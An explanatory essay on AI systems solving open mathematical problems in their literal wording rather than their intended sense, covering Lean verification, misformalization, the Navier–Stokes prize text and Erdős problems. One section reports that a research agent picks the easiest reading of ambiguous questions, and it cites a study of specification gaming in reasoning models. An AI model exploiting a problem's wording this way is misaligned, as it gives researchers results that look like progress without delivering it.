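# When AI Solves a Mathematical Problem as Written: Whether It Counts as an Advance, and How the Wording Matters

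## A problem, its written statement and the question behind it

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Artificial intelligence systems have answered a growing number of these questions since late 2025. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories, including Tao, wrote that language models had become able to solve major open problems in many fields.

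Some of these solutions settle a problem as worded but don't answer what the person who posed it wanted to know. The best-known disputed case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, which relied on an external force that the official wording allowed but most experts left out. Other solutions answer the intended question but draw the complaint that nobody understands the answer.

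Three terms help distinguish these complaints. The *statement* (or *formulation*) of a problem is its exact wording, including any side conditions, and a solution is right or wrong relative to that wording. The *intended question* is what the people who posed the problem or worked on it wanted to know, whether or not the statement captures it. *Fidelity* is how closely the two match. Anyone assessing a solution therefore has to judge whether the proof is correct, whether the statement it proves matches the intended question, and whether the result matters.

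Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, made all three judgements when they graded an AI agent's answers to open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They counted the technically correct answers, then the "meaningfully correct" ones that addressed the intended problem, and then considered how significant those were. They wrote that non-mathematicians or verification software can establish correctness, but only expert mathematicians can accurately evaluate significance.

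### One missing condition

A small example is the question of for which whole numbers n ≥ 2 there are positive integers a and b whose product is divisible by n.

The answer is all of them. If a = n and b = 1, the product is n, which n divides. This is a *trivial solution*, a correct answer to the statement that exists only because somebody omitted or misworded a side condition.

Now require a and b to be smaller than n. For n = 6 the pair 2 and 3 works, and for n = 4 the pair 2 and 2. For n = 7 no pair works, however long one looks. The answer has become exactly the composite numbers, meaning those that are a product of two smaller whole numbers, and the proof has two halves:

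- If n is composite, then n = rs with r and s both smaller than n. Take a = r and b = s.
- If n is prime, suppose that n divides ab. By Euclid's lemma, a prime that divides a product divides at least one of the factors, so n divides a or n divides b. But a positive multiple of n is at least n, and both a and b are smaller than n. No such pair exists.

Every whole number from 2 upwards is either prime or composite, so this settles the matter.

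The solution to the first version works because n divides itself, which is true whether n is prime or composite. The words "smaller than n" serve only to exclude that solution. Many side conditions in mathematics likewise exclude a degenerate object that would otherwise settle the question without showing anything about other objects.

Not every patch works. Forbidding a and b to equal n still allows a = 2n with b = 1, and requiring both to be greater than 1 still allows a = n with b = 2. Requiring that n divide neither a nor b works. It gives the composites again, because replacing a and b by their remainders on division by n makes both positive and smaller than n, and n still divides their product.

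Research problems have the same weakness. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of problems written for computer checking, cites Erdős Problem 978. The problem originally asked whether infinitely many values f(n) of a polynomial f of degree k are (k−2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. If p<sup>k−2</sup> divides every value of f for some prime p, then no value is (k−2)-power-free and the answer is trivially "no". Several attempts to write the problem in a formal language led to a new wording that rules out this case and adds other hypotheses.

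Even in the small example, an answer can pass one of the three judgements and fail another. The solution a = n is correct, but it misses the intended question if the questioner had factorization in mind. The answer "the composite numbers" is correct and faithful, but it has no research value because Euclid's lemma is more than two thousand years old. Feng and colleagues found that unintended readings often, but not always, led to trivial solutions.

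### What Lean certifies

Software can now do most of the checking for correctness, using an idea that is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form. Ordinary proofs skip steps and leave the reader to fill them in.

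Lean is a programming language that makes fully written-out proofs practicable. A *formal proof* is a proof in such a language, and a program, in Lean's case a component known as the kernel, checks every step of it. In Lean the careless version of the small question looks like this:

```
theorem careless (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ n ∣ a * b :=
  ⟨n, 1, by omega, by omega, by simp⟩
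```

The first two lines state that for every natural number n of at least 2 there exist positive a and b such that n divides their product. The last line proves this by taking a = n and b = 1, leaving three small checks to automatic routines. Lean accepts the proof, which is valid. If the author adds the conditions a < n and b < n to the second line, Lean rightly rejects the proof, since the theorem is then false for every prime n. But Lean cannot check whether the statement should have included those conditions.

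The official manual draws this line itself. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question what the theorem means, and then sets out a ladder of checks that serve only the former:

- Two blue check marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted the proof, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They appear even when an earlier result in the chain has a gap, which Lean users mark with the placeholder `sorry`.
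- A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps. A complete proof in the standard system uses at most three axioms, and any other entry in the list is a warning.
- A separate program, lean4checker, replays the stored proof through the kernel, which catches some bugs and some dishonest tricks.
- The strictest tool, comparator, is for proofs that may be trying to mislead, a class in which the manual includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and compares what it proves with that file.

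According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as the challenge file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Users can also run a second, independent kernel, so that only one of the two has to be right. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, runs them on valid proofs and on invalid ones that they should reject. Errors in the checking itself are therefore a small and shrinking concern. The manual still lists the assumption that the challenge file contains no human error and does not present the theorem misleadingly, which no tool can guarantee.

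That assumption can fail in crude ways. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a proof, warns that anyone can define a complicated-looking statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, although it says something else. One can even redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. The guide says a Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the claim, unless the statement is already in Mathlib, the shared Lean library whose maintainers have checked its famous conjectures.

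A Lean expert can compare the formal text with the English, but judging whether the English says what the poser meant takes someone who knows the field. The meaning can change in either step, from intention to English or from English to Lean, and the result is a *misformalization*, a formal statement that does not say what the intended mathematical statement says. Faithfulness is separate from truth, so a false conjecture can have a faithful formal version. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tells its assessors to judge whether the formal text represents the objects, hypotheses and relationships correctly, regardless of whether the statement is true or its proof succeeds.

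Software verification has the same limit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that software engineers have long understood that a formal proof of a program guarantees only that the program meets its specification. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they wanted.

### Why readers repair a statement and solvers may not

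Most mathematicians, asked the careless question, would guess that the questioner wanted a and b below n. They would answer that question, perhaps without noticing the change, rather than reply "all n, take a = n". Informal texts depend on this habit. *Formal Conjectures* observes that they may exclude trivial cases without describing them, whereas a formal version must state every exclusion.

Readers repair the statement using knowledge from outside it, such as the conventions of the field and roughly how hard its questions are. The fact that somebody thought the question worth asking is also evidence. If a problem has been on a list for forty years, a reading that makes it solvable in one line is probably wrong.

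A program that searches for proofs in Lean has only the formal statement, and it succeeds when the kernel accepts a proof. By that standard a = n is a valid proof, and it is the shortest one, so an efficient search will tend to find it first. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures therefore inspect by hand any proof that a system produces for an open conjecture, in case it has settled a misformalized version. Because automated provers take statements literally, the maintainers also run them over the collection and read the results, which mostly reveal faulty statements.

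Language models that work in ordinary English, by contrast, have been trained on a great deal of mathematics and could in principle infer what a question is for, but they often fail to. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports this failure in Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent whose answers Feng and colleagues graded. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even when a human expert would see at once that nobody intended it. The paper connects this with specification gaming, the machine-learning term for satisfying the literal wording of a task but missing its purpose.

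There is experimental evidence for that general tendency. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on tasks where they could score highly by doing something the designers did not want. Every model exploited the specification at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, five of which involved no programming. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful outputs, raised the rate substantially. Countermeasures applied at the time of use lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. These results make it plausible that training pushes models towards convenient readings of a problem, but the tasks were constructed and were not research problems, so the results cannot show that this happened in any particular proof.

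Feng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for most of the unintended readings in their own study. Aletheia had not been given the conventions of the website the problems came from, and several technical terms have two legitimate meanings. "Convolution", for example, can mean either of two operations on sequences. A human newcomer given only the same text could have made the same mistakes. The cause matters because supplying definitions corrects ignorance of a convention but does little to correct a trained preference for the easy reading.

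### Answer, method, understanding

Even if the proof is correct and the statement is faithful, the significance of the result still has to be judged. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes a five-level scale for this, from negligible novelty (such as an exercise for a doctoral student) through an ordinary publishable paper to a once-in-a-generation landmark. The paper leaves the ranking to experts in the particular area and does not explain what a result must contribute to rank high. There are at least three possible answers.

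One is the answer, for example that the conjecture is true, that it is false, or that the number is 17. In the small example, the answer is "the composite numbers". Other people can build on an answer without reading the proof.

Another is the method, which may work on problems that nobody had in mind at the time. In the example, the method is Euclid's lemma, which number theorists use constantly. A method can be new even when the answer is already known. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* describes how an AI model computed a family of constants, known as eigenweights, that the mathematicians Feng, Yun and Zhang had already computed. The three preferred the model's argument to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper with it. Lean's verdict gives no information about the method. As *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains, Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition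 as equal. The paper's example is Proposition 6 of Book I of Euclid's *Elements*, for which a valid Lean proof argues by symmetry and reproduces none of Euclid's steps.

The remaining candidate is understanding, a grasp of why the answer is what it is. The small example is the question of when two non-zero numbers can multiply to zero on a clock with n hours, where n counts as zero. The answer explains why division by any non-zero number works on a clock with a prime number of hours and fails on every other clock. People can also gain understanding without finding an answer. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls that at about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between successive cubes, then differences of those differences. He made no progress on the theorem, but he discovered that repeated differences of nth powers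 end in the constant n!, and he understood the topic far better when a teacher later reached it.

Mathematicians rank a problem, its written statement and the question behind it differently. The Fields Medallists' declaration, as quoted by Gowers, describes problem-solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. The proxy used to be a good one because solving a famous problem usually meant that somebody had found a new insight, method or concept, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration. William Thurston took a similar position in 1994, writing that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

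Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, grants that answers are useful but argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If he is right, understanding also matters for fidelity, because whoever writes the statement has to know what to ask. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that most of a proof's contribution lies in the process by which people arrive at it. A reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof would do more for mathematics than a lone genius who solves the problem and tells nobody. The paper concedes this because mathematics is a group activity.

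Gowers, a Fields Medallist himself, declined to sign. In his view, mathematicians range from those who want understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems because it helps them understand, and he does not want to tell either group that it is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but questions whether "understanding" has a fixed meaning. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

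## Mis-stated problems before AI, and the Clay Institute's wording of 2000

Mathematicians wrote down wrong statements long before programs could exploit them. In one famous case, a mathematician refuted his own statement, and the question he replaced it with took almost a century to answer.

### Poincaré's test for a sphere

Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wanted a way to recognise the three-dimensional sphere, which is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in four-dimensional space. It is the analogue of the surface of a ball, one dimension up. Topology ignores stretching and bending, so a crumpled sphere still counts as a sphere, and the test can't depend on lengths or angles.

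Poincaré used homology, a way of detecting holes in a space by checking which loops and closed surfaces form the boundary of something inside it. In the three-dimensional sphere, every loop is the boundary of some surface. In 1900 he claimed that any closed three-dimensional space with the same homology as this sphere must be the sphere.

But a loop can bound a surface and still be impossible to shrink to a point. For example, a loop around the waist of a two-holed doughnut, between the holes, bounds the left half of the doughnut's surface. It can't shrink to a point without leaving the surface, because there is a hole on either side.

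In 1904 Poincaré constructed a three-dimensional space in which every loop bounds a surface but some loops cannot shrink. He described its loops algebraically. To multiply two loops that start and end at the same point, travel along one and then the other. The result is the *fundamental group*, in which 1 stands for any loop that shrinks to a point. In Poincaré's space two loops a and b generate the whole group, subject to two relations:

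a⁴ba⁻¹b = 1 and b⁻²a⁻¹ba⁻¹ = 1

Homology doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, so one can add up the exponents. The relations become 3a + 2b = 0 and −2a − b = 0. The second gives b = −2a, and substituting that into the first gives a = 0, so b = 0 too. Homology therefore detects no nontrivial loops in the space.

To show that the group is not trivial when order matters, Poincaré added a further relation, (a⁻¹b)² = 1. With it, the other two relations reduce to a⁵ = 1 and b³ = 1, and the three define the group of the 60 rotations of an icosahedron. Adding a relation cannot make a group larger, so the original group has at least 60 elements and is not trivial. The space therefore has loops that cannot shrink to a point, so it is not a sphere.

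Poincaré then asked whether a closed three-dimensional space must be the sphere if it meets the stronger condition that every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. He did not answer the question. It became known as the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in preprints of 2002 and 2003.

The 1904 space refuted the statement of 1900 but left open the intended question of how to recognise a sphere. The counterexample was far from trivial, because it showed that homology does not capture everything about loops and pointed to the condition that should replace it. It did not depend on a degenerate case that someone had forgotten to exclude.

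### Lakatos on Euler's formula

*Proofs and Refutations*, by the Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos, is about this kind of repair. It appeared as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. It is a dialogue between a teacher and his students about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

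The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The first step is to remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a plane, so that the claim becomes V − E + F = 1. The second is to cut every remaining face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The third is to remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, which also leaves V − E + F unchanged. The last remaining triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

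The students reply with solids for which the formula is false:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing on one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One student refuses to accept the counterexamples as polyhedra. He redefines a polyhedron as a surface instead of a solid, so the hollow cube becomes two separate polyhedra, each of which obeys the formula. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It saves the formula every time, but the definition changes whenever somebody finds a new counterexample, and nobody learns why the formula holds when it does.

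Another student makes a safer claim, asserting the formula only for convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. That version is true, but it excludes many dented solids that also satisfy the formula. The student chose convexity only because none of the counterexamples happened to be convex.

The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that each counterexample breaks. When a face is removed from the picture frame, the rest cannot be flattened onto a plane, so the first step fails. The cube with a smaller cube on top has a ring-shaped face. A cut from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge does not divide the face in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face, and the second step fails. The teacher adds both conditions to the theorem, so that it applies only to polyhedra that can be flattened once a face is removed and whose faces are divided in two by any cut across them.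 Lakatos calls this "lemma-incorporation".

The last method gives the best repairs because anyone can check the reason for each condition, whereas a redefinition depends on somebody's sense of what the word was supposed to mean. But the teacher's method needs a proof, and whoever poses an open problem does not have one, so they must guess which conditions will matter.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

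In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems. In Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the book about them, a chapter on Poincaré's conjecture comes directly after one on fluids by the American analyst Charles Fefferman. His text is the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem. The current copy, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, starts from these equations for a fluid in three dimensions:

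∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

div u = 0

u(x, 0) = u°(x)

The unknowns are the velocity u(x, t) and the pressure p(x, t) at position x and time t. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right:

- ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point.
- (u · ∇)u accounts for the fluid carrying its own velocity along with it. It is the only term in which u multiplies itself, and most of the difficulty comes from it.
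- νΔu is friction within the fluid. The viscosity ν is a positive constant, and the term tends to even out differences in velocity.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure to low pressure.
- f(x, t) is the external force.

The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. The third gives the fluid's initial velocity.

Fefferman then adds conditions to exclude physically unreasonable solutions. In the whole of space, the initial velocity must be smooth and decay quickly at large distances: for every K, u° and each of its derivatives must be smaller than some constant times (1 + |x|)<sup>−K</sup>. The force must satisfy the same kind of bound with (1 + |x| + t)<sup>−K</sup>, so it fades in time as well as in space. A solution counts only if u and p are smooth for all t ≥ 0 and the total kinetic energy stays bounded, meaning ∫|u(x, t)|²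 dx < C for all t. Alternatively, the whole setup can repeat with period 1 in each direction, like a fluid in a box whose opposite walls are joined, which avoids questions about infinity. There is then no energy condition, and the force has to fade only in time.

Fefferman's example of a force is gravity, although constant gravity never fades and so breaks his conditions. This is harmless in unbounded space, because a pressure that rises steadily across space can balance a uniform force, but in a periodic box the same balancing turned out to cause a problem.

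To win the prize, a solver has to prove one of four alternatives.

| | Setting | Initial velocity | Force | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole space | Any that meets the conditions | Zero | A smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time |
| B | Periodic | Any that meets the conditions | Zero | A smooth periodic solution exists for all time |
| C | Whole space | One of the solver's choosing | One of the solver's choosing | No smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time |
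| D | Periodic | One of the solver's choosing | One of the solver's choosing | No smooth periodic solution exists for all time |

The conditions on the force rule out trivial solutions to C, just as "smaller than n" rules out trivial answers to a question about factors. Without them, one could take any smooth incompressible flow w(x) that is zero outside some bounded region, set u = w(x)/(1 − t) with zero pressure, and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. The speed grows without bound as t approaches 1, but so does the force, which is therefore not smooth at t = 1, so Fefferman's conditions exclude this example. A proof of C has to make the velocity blow up while the force and all its derivatives stay finite.

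### Why C does not refute A

Suppose somebody finds an initial velocity in the whole of space from which the fluid breaks down with no force acting on it. The same initial velocity proves C, because a force of zero satisfies every condition on f. So if A is false, C is true.

Proving C does not disprove A, because the proof may use a non-zero force, and A is only about fluids on which no force acts. A and C can both be true, since every unforced fluid might stay smooth forever while some particular force makes one break down. C refutes a stronger claim than A, that a smooth solution exists for every permitted initial velocity and every permitted force, but that claim isn't on Fefferman's list. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D with a non-zero force, which leaves A and B open.

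Fefferman explained that he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Someone trying to prove that solutions exist may ignore forces, and someone trying to prove breakdown may use one. Because each gets the easier version of their task, the two tasks are not opposites.

His text gives mixed evidence about what he considered central to the problem. The equations include the force from the first line. But when he surveys what was known, he describes the alternatives in terms of the initial velocity alone: either A and B hold, or some smooth initial velocity leads to a solution that lasts only a finite time. The partial results he lists in support of A and B are also about unforced flow. Solutions exist for all time in two dimensions, and in three dimensions if the initial velocity is small enough. For any initial velocity, they exist for a short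 time. He ends with a hope for new methods as much as for an answer, remarking that understanding of fluids is "at a very primitive level" and that a solution will probably need deep new ideas.

### A missing condition on the pressure

In the periodic alternatives Fefferman required the velocity to repeat from box to box but forgot to require the same of the pressure. A simple example shows what this lets in. Take a fluid at rest with no force, choose any function of time V(t) with V(0) = 0, and set

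u(x, t) = V(t), p(x, t) = −V′(t) · x

The whole fluid moves as one block with velocity V(t). The velocity is the same everywhere, so it is periodic in space, and the equations all hold. The pressure rises steadily and without limit in one direction, which pushes the fluid. If V(t) grows without bound as t approaches 1, the fluid accelerates to infinite speed even though nothing has disturbed it.

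In the journal article *Solutions to three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations for incompressible fluids*, Jormakka (2010) took the Clay Institute's wording literally. He gave explicit periodic solutions with non-periodic pressure and observed that they are not unique. He used them to construct an initial velocity and a periodic force with a smooth solution that cannot continue for all time, and he maintained that this solved the prize problem.

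The toy example shows why such an argument is weak. The fluid whose speed becomes infinite has the same initial velocity and the same zero force as a fluid that stays at rest, which is a valid solution for all time. D requires that no smooth periodic solution lasts for all time, so when solutions are not unique, showing that one of them breaks down is not enough to prove D.

Jormakka answered criticism of his claim in a later revision, where he also discussed how Clay should correct the problem statement. Specialists continued to treat the problem as open. Clay did amend the text, and the current copy ends with errata, the first of which adds the condition that the pressure be periodic. The errata are undated and unexplained, so it is unclear whether Jormakka's article prompted them. The first erratum assigns the new condition to equation (8), which in the current text is about the initial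 velocity and the force. The next erratum corrects two wrong signs in a formula it numbers (10), but that formula is (12) in the current text. The errata's equation numbers are evidently two too low, and the pressure condition belongs with equation (10), where Fefferman requires the velocity of the solution to be periodic.

### What the loophole did to the logic

A year after Jormakka's article, Tao (2011), in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem*, proved that the forced and unforced periodic problems are equivalent without the missing condition that the pressure be periodic. So if every unforced periodic flow stays smooth, then for every initial velocity and every smooth periodic force there is a solution that stays smooth.

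His proof removes the force by a change of viewpoint:

1. Arrange for the force to average zero over the box. A preliminary change of frame takes care of any average push.
2. Describe the fluid from an accelerating frame, one that has moved by wt² after time t, where w is a fixed vector. The acceleration of the frame appears as a uniform push, and a pressure that rises steadily in one direction can absorb it.
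3. Choose w to be very long and to point in an "irrational" direction, so that a path along it never closes up in the periodic box. The force now sweeps past the fluid so fast that its pushes in different directions nearly cancel.
4. By assumption the unforced fluid has a smooth solution up to time T. Tao shows that a force whose effects cancel this thoroughly cannot destroy it, so the fluid in the accelerating frame has a smooth solution too.
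5. Return to the original frame. The original force now has a smooth solution, with a pressure that is not periodic.

The argument as described works up to any chosen time T, and Tao notes that a frame with a suitably growing acceleration gives a solution for all time.

This means the loophole could not have given an easy proof of D. Under the original wording, a valid proof of D would also have refuted B, the question without a force, so the force gave the solver no advantage.

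Without the pressure condition, B and D were exact opposites, and proving either would have settled the unforced periodic problem. Requiring the pressure to be periodic makes the accelerating frame unavailable, so that equivalence no longer holds. It also makes D easier to prove, because there are fewer candidate solutions to rule out. The correction removed a set of unphysical solutions and opened a gap between the forced and unforced periodic problems, like the one that already existed between A and C. Tao wrote that he knew of no way other than the accelerating frame to get from smooth unforced flows to smooth forced ones. Specialists could therefore read in 2011 that nobody had linked the forced and unforced problems for fluids in the whole of space.

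Tao found a similar trap in the conditions on the initial velocity. The analyst Andrea Bertozzi had asked him whether the answer depends on how fast that velocity dies away. If the only requirements are that it be smooth and that the squares of the velocity and its first derivatives have finite integrals, then for some initial velocities no smooth solution with finite energy exists for any length of time, however short. These examples rely on a technicality, although they look close to a disproof of A. The pressure depends on the velocity everywhere at once, and if the second derivatives far away are large enough, the pressure can fail to be twice differentiable in time at the starting instant. The solution may still be smooth at later times. Fefferman's condition of rapid decay happens to exclude these examples. Tao's repair for the wider class is to ask for "almost smooth" solutions, which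 may lack some derivatives in time at t = 0 but are smooth from then on. He got this condition from the mechanism of the counterexample, much as Lakatos's teacher would have done.

The paper's main theorem is a set of implications among more than a dozen versions of the problem. Tao isolated a single conjecture, about forced periodic flows with somewhat rougher initial velocities and forces than Fefferman allows, that would imply both A and B. He also showed that, apart from technical qualifications, the whole-space problem follows from the periodic one. These results do not settle any version, and Tao wrote that his arguments "do not begin to address the main issue", the behaviour of the fluid at very small scales.

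On the map, Tao's single conjecture also implies that every forced flow in the whole of space stays smooth. OpenAI's proof of C contradicts this, so the conjecture is false, which rules out one possible way to prove A and B. But nothing on the map implies that A is also false.

### What the prize requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* date from 26 September 2018, eight years after Jormakka's article. The institute will consider a solution only if it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and the mathematical community has generally accepted it. Nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute.

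Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's full *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a qualifying outlet is normally a journal of worldwide repute that has a named editorial board and is refereed by experts. Clay can relax these requirements if specialists advise that a published solution is probably correct. To judge acceptance, the institute may look at later publications, conferences and awards. If it then decides that a solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

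Under Clay's rules, only a complete solution to the problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description" is eligible, and a paper on a closely related question is not. A proof of C meets that requirement as well as a proof of A does. But Clay must also find that the solution has "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by" the description, and Clay alone decides what that means. A reader who thinks those questions go beyond the four alternatives could find some support for the objection in this second requirement.

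Clay planned for a mis-statement in five of its seven problems. If someone finds a counterexample to one of these, but the problem survives after being reformulated or losing a special case, the institute may pay the finder a small prize from separate funds. Poincaré's space of 1904, a counterexample to his own claim of 1900, would have been a good candidate had that claim been on the list. Navier–Stokes and P versus NP are the exceptions, because an answer in either direction is supposed to count as a solution. A proof of Navier–Stokes statement C or D therefore goes through the standard procedure, which has no small prize for exposing a fault in the wording. Clay gives the solver no reasons for its decision and normally keeps the records of its deliberations closed for fifty years.

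## Erdős problems solved in unintended versions, late 2025 to January 2026

Few open problems are stated as carefully as the Clay Institute's, which came with official descriptions. Many of the problems that AI systems began answering in late 2025 started as a sentence or two in a paper by Paul Erdős. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, offering cash prizes from ten dollars to several thousand for some of the answers. He died in 1996, so he can't clarify what he meant.

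### A list with an editor

In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's questions on a website, erdosproblems.com, at first for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Bloom tells the site's readers that he has sometimes rewritten a statement to make it more elegant or easier to parse, and asks them to report any accidental changes to the content.

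Bloom's page is therefore one more place where an error can enter between the question Erdős printed and its Lean version. Some errors are misprints, such as the one in Problem 1041 that mathematicians corrected while working with GPT-5, an OpenAI model.

"Open" had a weak meaning on the site. Feng and colleagues quote a rough definition, that "at least 1 professional mathematician attempted and failed to find a previously published solution" online. This definition doesn't require anybody to have tried to solve the problem. Bloom warns in a disclaimer on open problems' pages that the status reflects his current belief and that there may be literature he doesn't know.

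Several events in late 2025 showed how much that disclaimer mattered. In October OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in print. The American mathematician Marshall Hall turned out to have published a counterexample to Problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model working alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

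Unlike those cases, in which the statement was fine and the answer already existed, Problems 124 and 728 had answers that appeared to be new but statements that were faulty.

### Problem 124: powers with or without the number 1

Given some whole-number bases, say 3, 4 and 7, which numbers can be made by adding their powers, using each power of each base at most once? Equivalently, which numbers are a sum of one number per base, each written in its own base with only the digits 0 and 1?

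The bases must be at least 3, because every number has only the digits 0 and 1 in binary. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must also add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The number theorist Carl Pomerance observed that when the sum is less than 1, some arbitrarily large numbers cannot be made. The problem asks whether a sum of at least 1 is also sufficient.

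Erdős posed this problem in two forms. The harder one is in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), which he wrote with Burr and colleagues. He posed the easier one alone, in two problem collections that appeared in 1997, shortly after his death. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of the Formal Conjectures collection, now states the two forms as separate theorems.

| | Paper of 1996 | Collections of 1997 |
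|---|---|---|
| Smallest power allowed for a base d | d<sup>k</sup>, for a chosen k ≥ 1 | d<sup>0</sup>, which is 1 |
| Common factors | No number above 1 may divide every base | No condition |
| What to prove | Every sufficiently large number can be made | Every sufficiently large number can be made |

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev describes picking several open problems by hand one Friday night in late November 2025 and giving them to Aristotle, a system built by the startup Harmonic to write proofs in Lean. The next morning he learned by email that Aristotle had solved Problem 124, in its easier 1997 form.

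That form follows from a known result called Brown's criterion, and the whole argument is short:

1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list starts 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. The 1 appears once for each base.
2. Suppose the powers used so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. Let M be the next power in the list. Adding M to each of those numbers gives every number from M to S + M. If M is at most S + 1 there is no gap, and the powers now make everything from 0 to S + M.
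3. M is never more than S + 1. Take one base d. Its powers used so far are 1, d, d² and so on up to d<sup>e−1</sup>, and they add up to (d<sup>e</sup> − 1)/(d − 1). The next power of d has not been used, so it is at least M, and this base has contributed at least (M − 1)/(d − 1) to S. Adding the contributions of all the bases gives at least M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.

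The argument can therefore continue forever, and it makes every positive number, including the small ones that Erdős was prepared to give up.

The argument depends on having the 1s. If k = 1, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15 cannot be made from it. Step 2 then has no unbroken range to extend. Step 3 also fails, because each base has lost its smallest powers, so S can fall short of M − 1 by a fixed amount however far one goes. The question is then whether the gaps eventually stop. The condition on common factors also matters without the 1s. The bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the size condition, but every power in their list is even, so no odd number can be made. Including the 1s removes this obstacle, which is why the 1997 form could be true without the condition.

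### Whether the easy version counted

The news spread on social media before many people had read the proof. On the Lean community's chat server, a participant started a discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), by asking whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formalizing research mathematics in Lean, first wanted confirmation that the formal statement represented Erdős's idea and that nobody had already published a solution.

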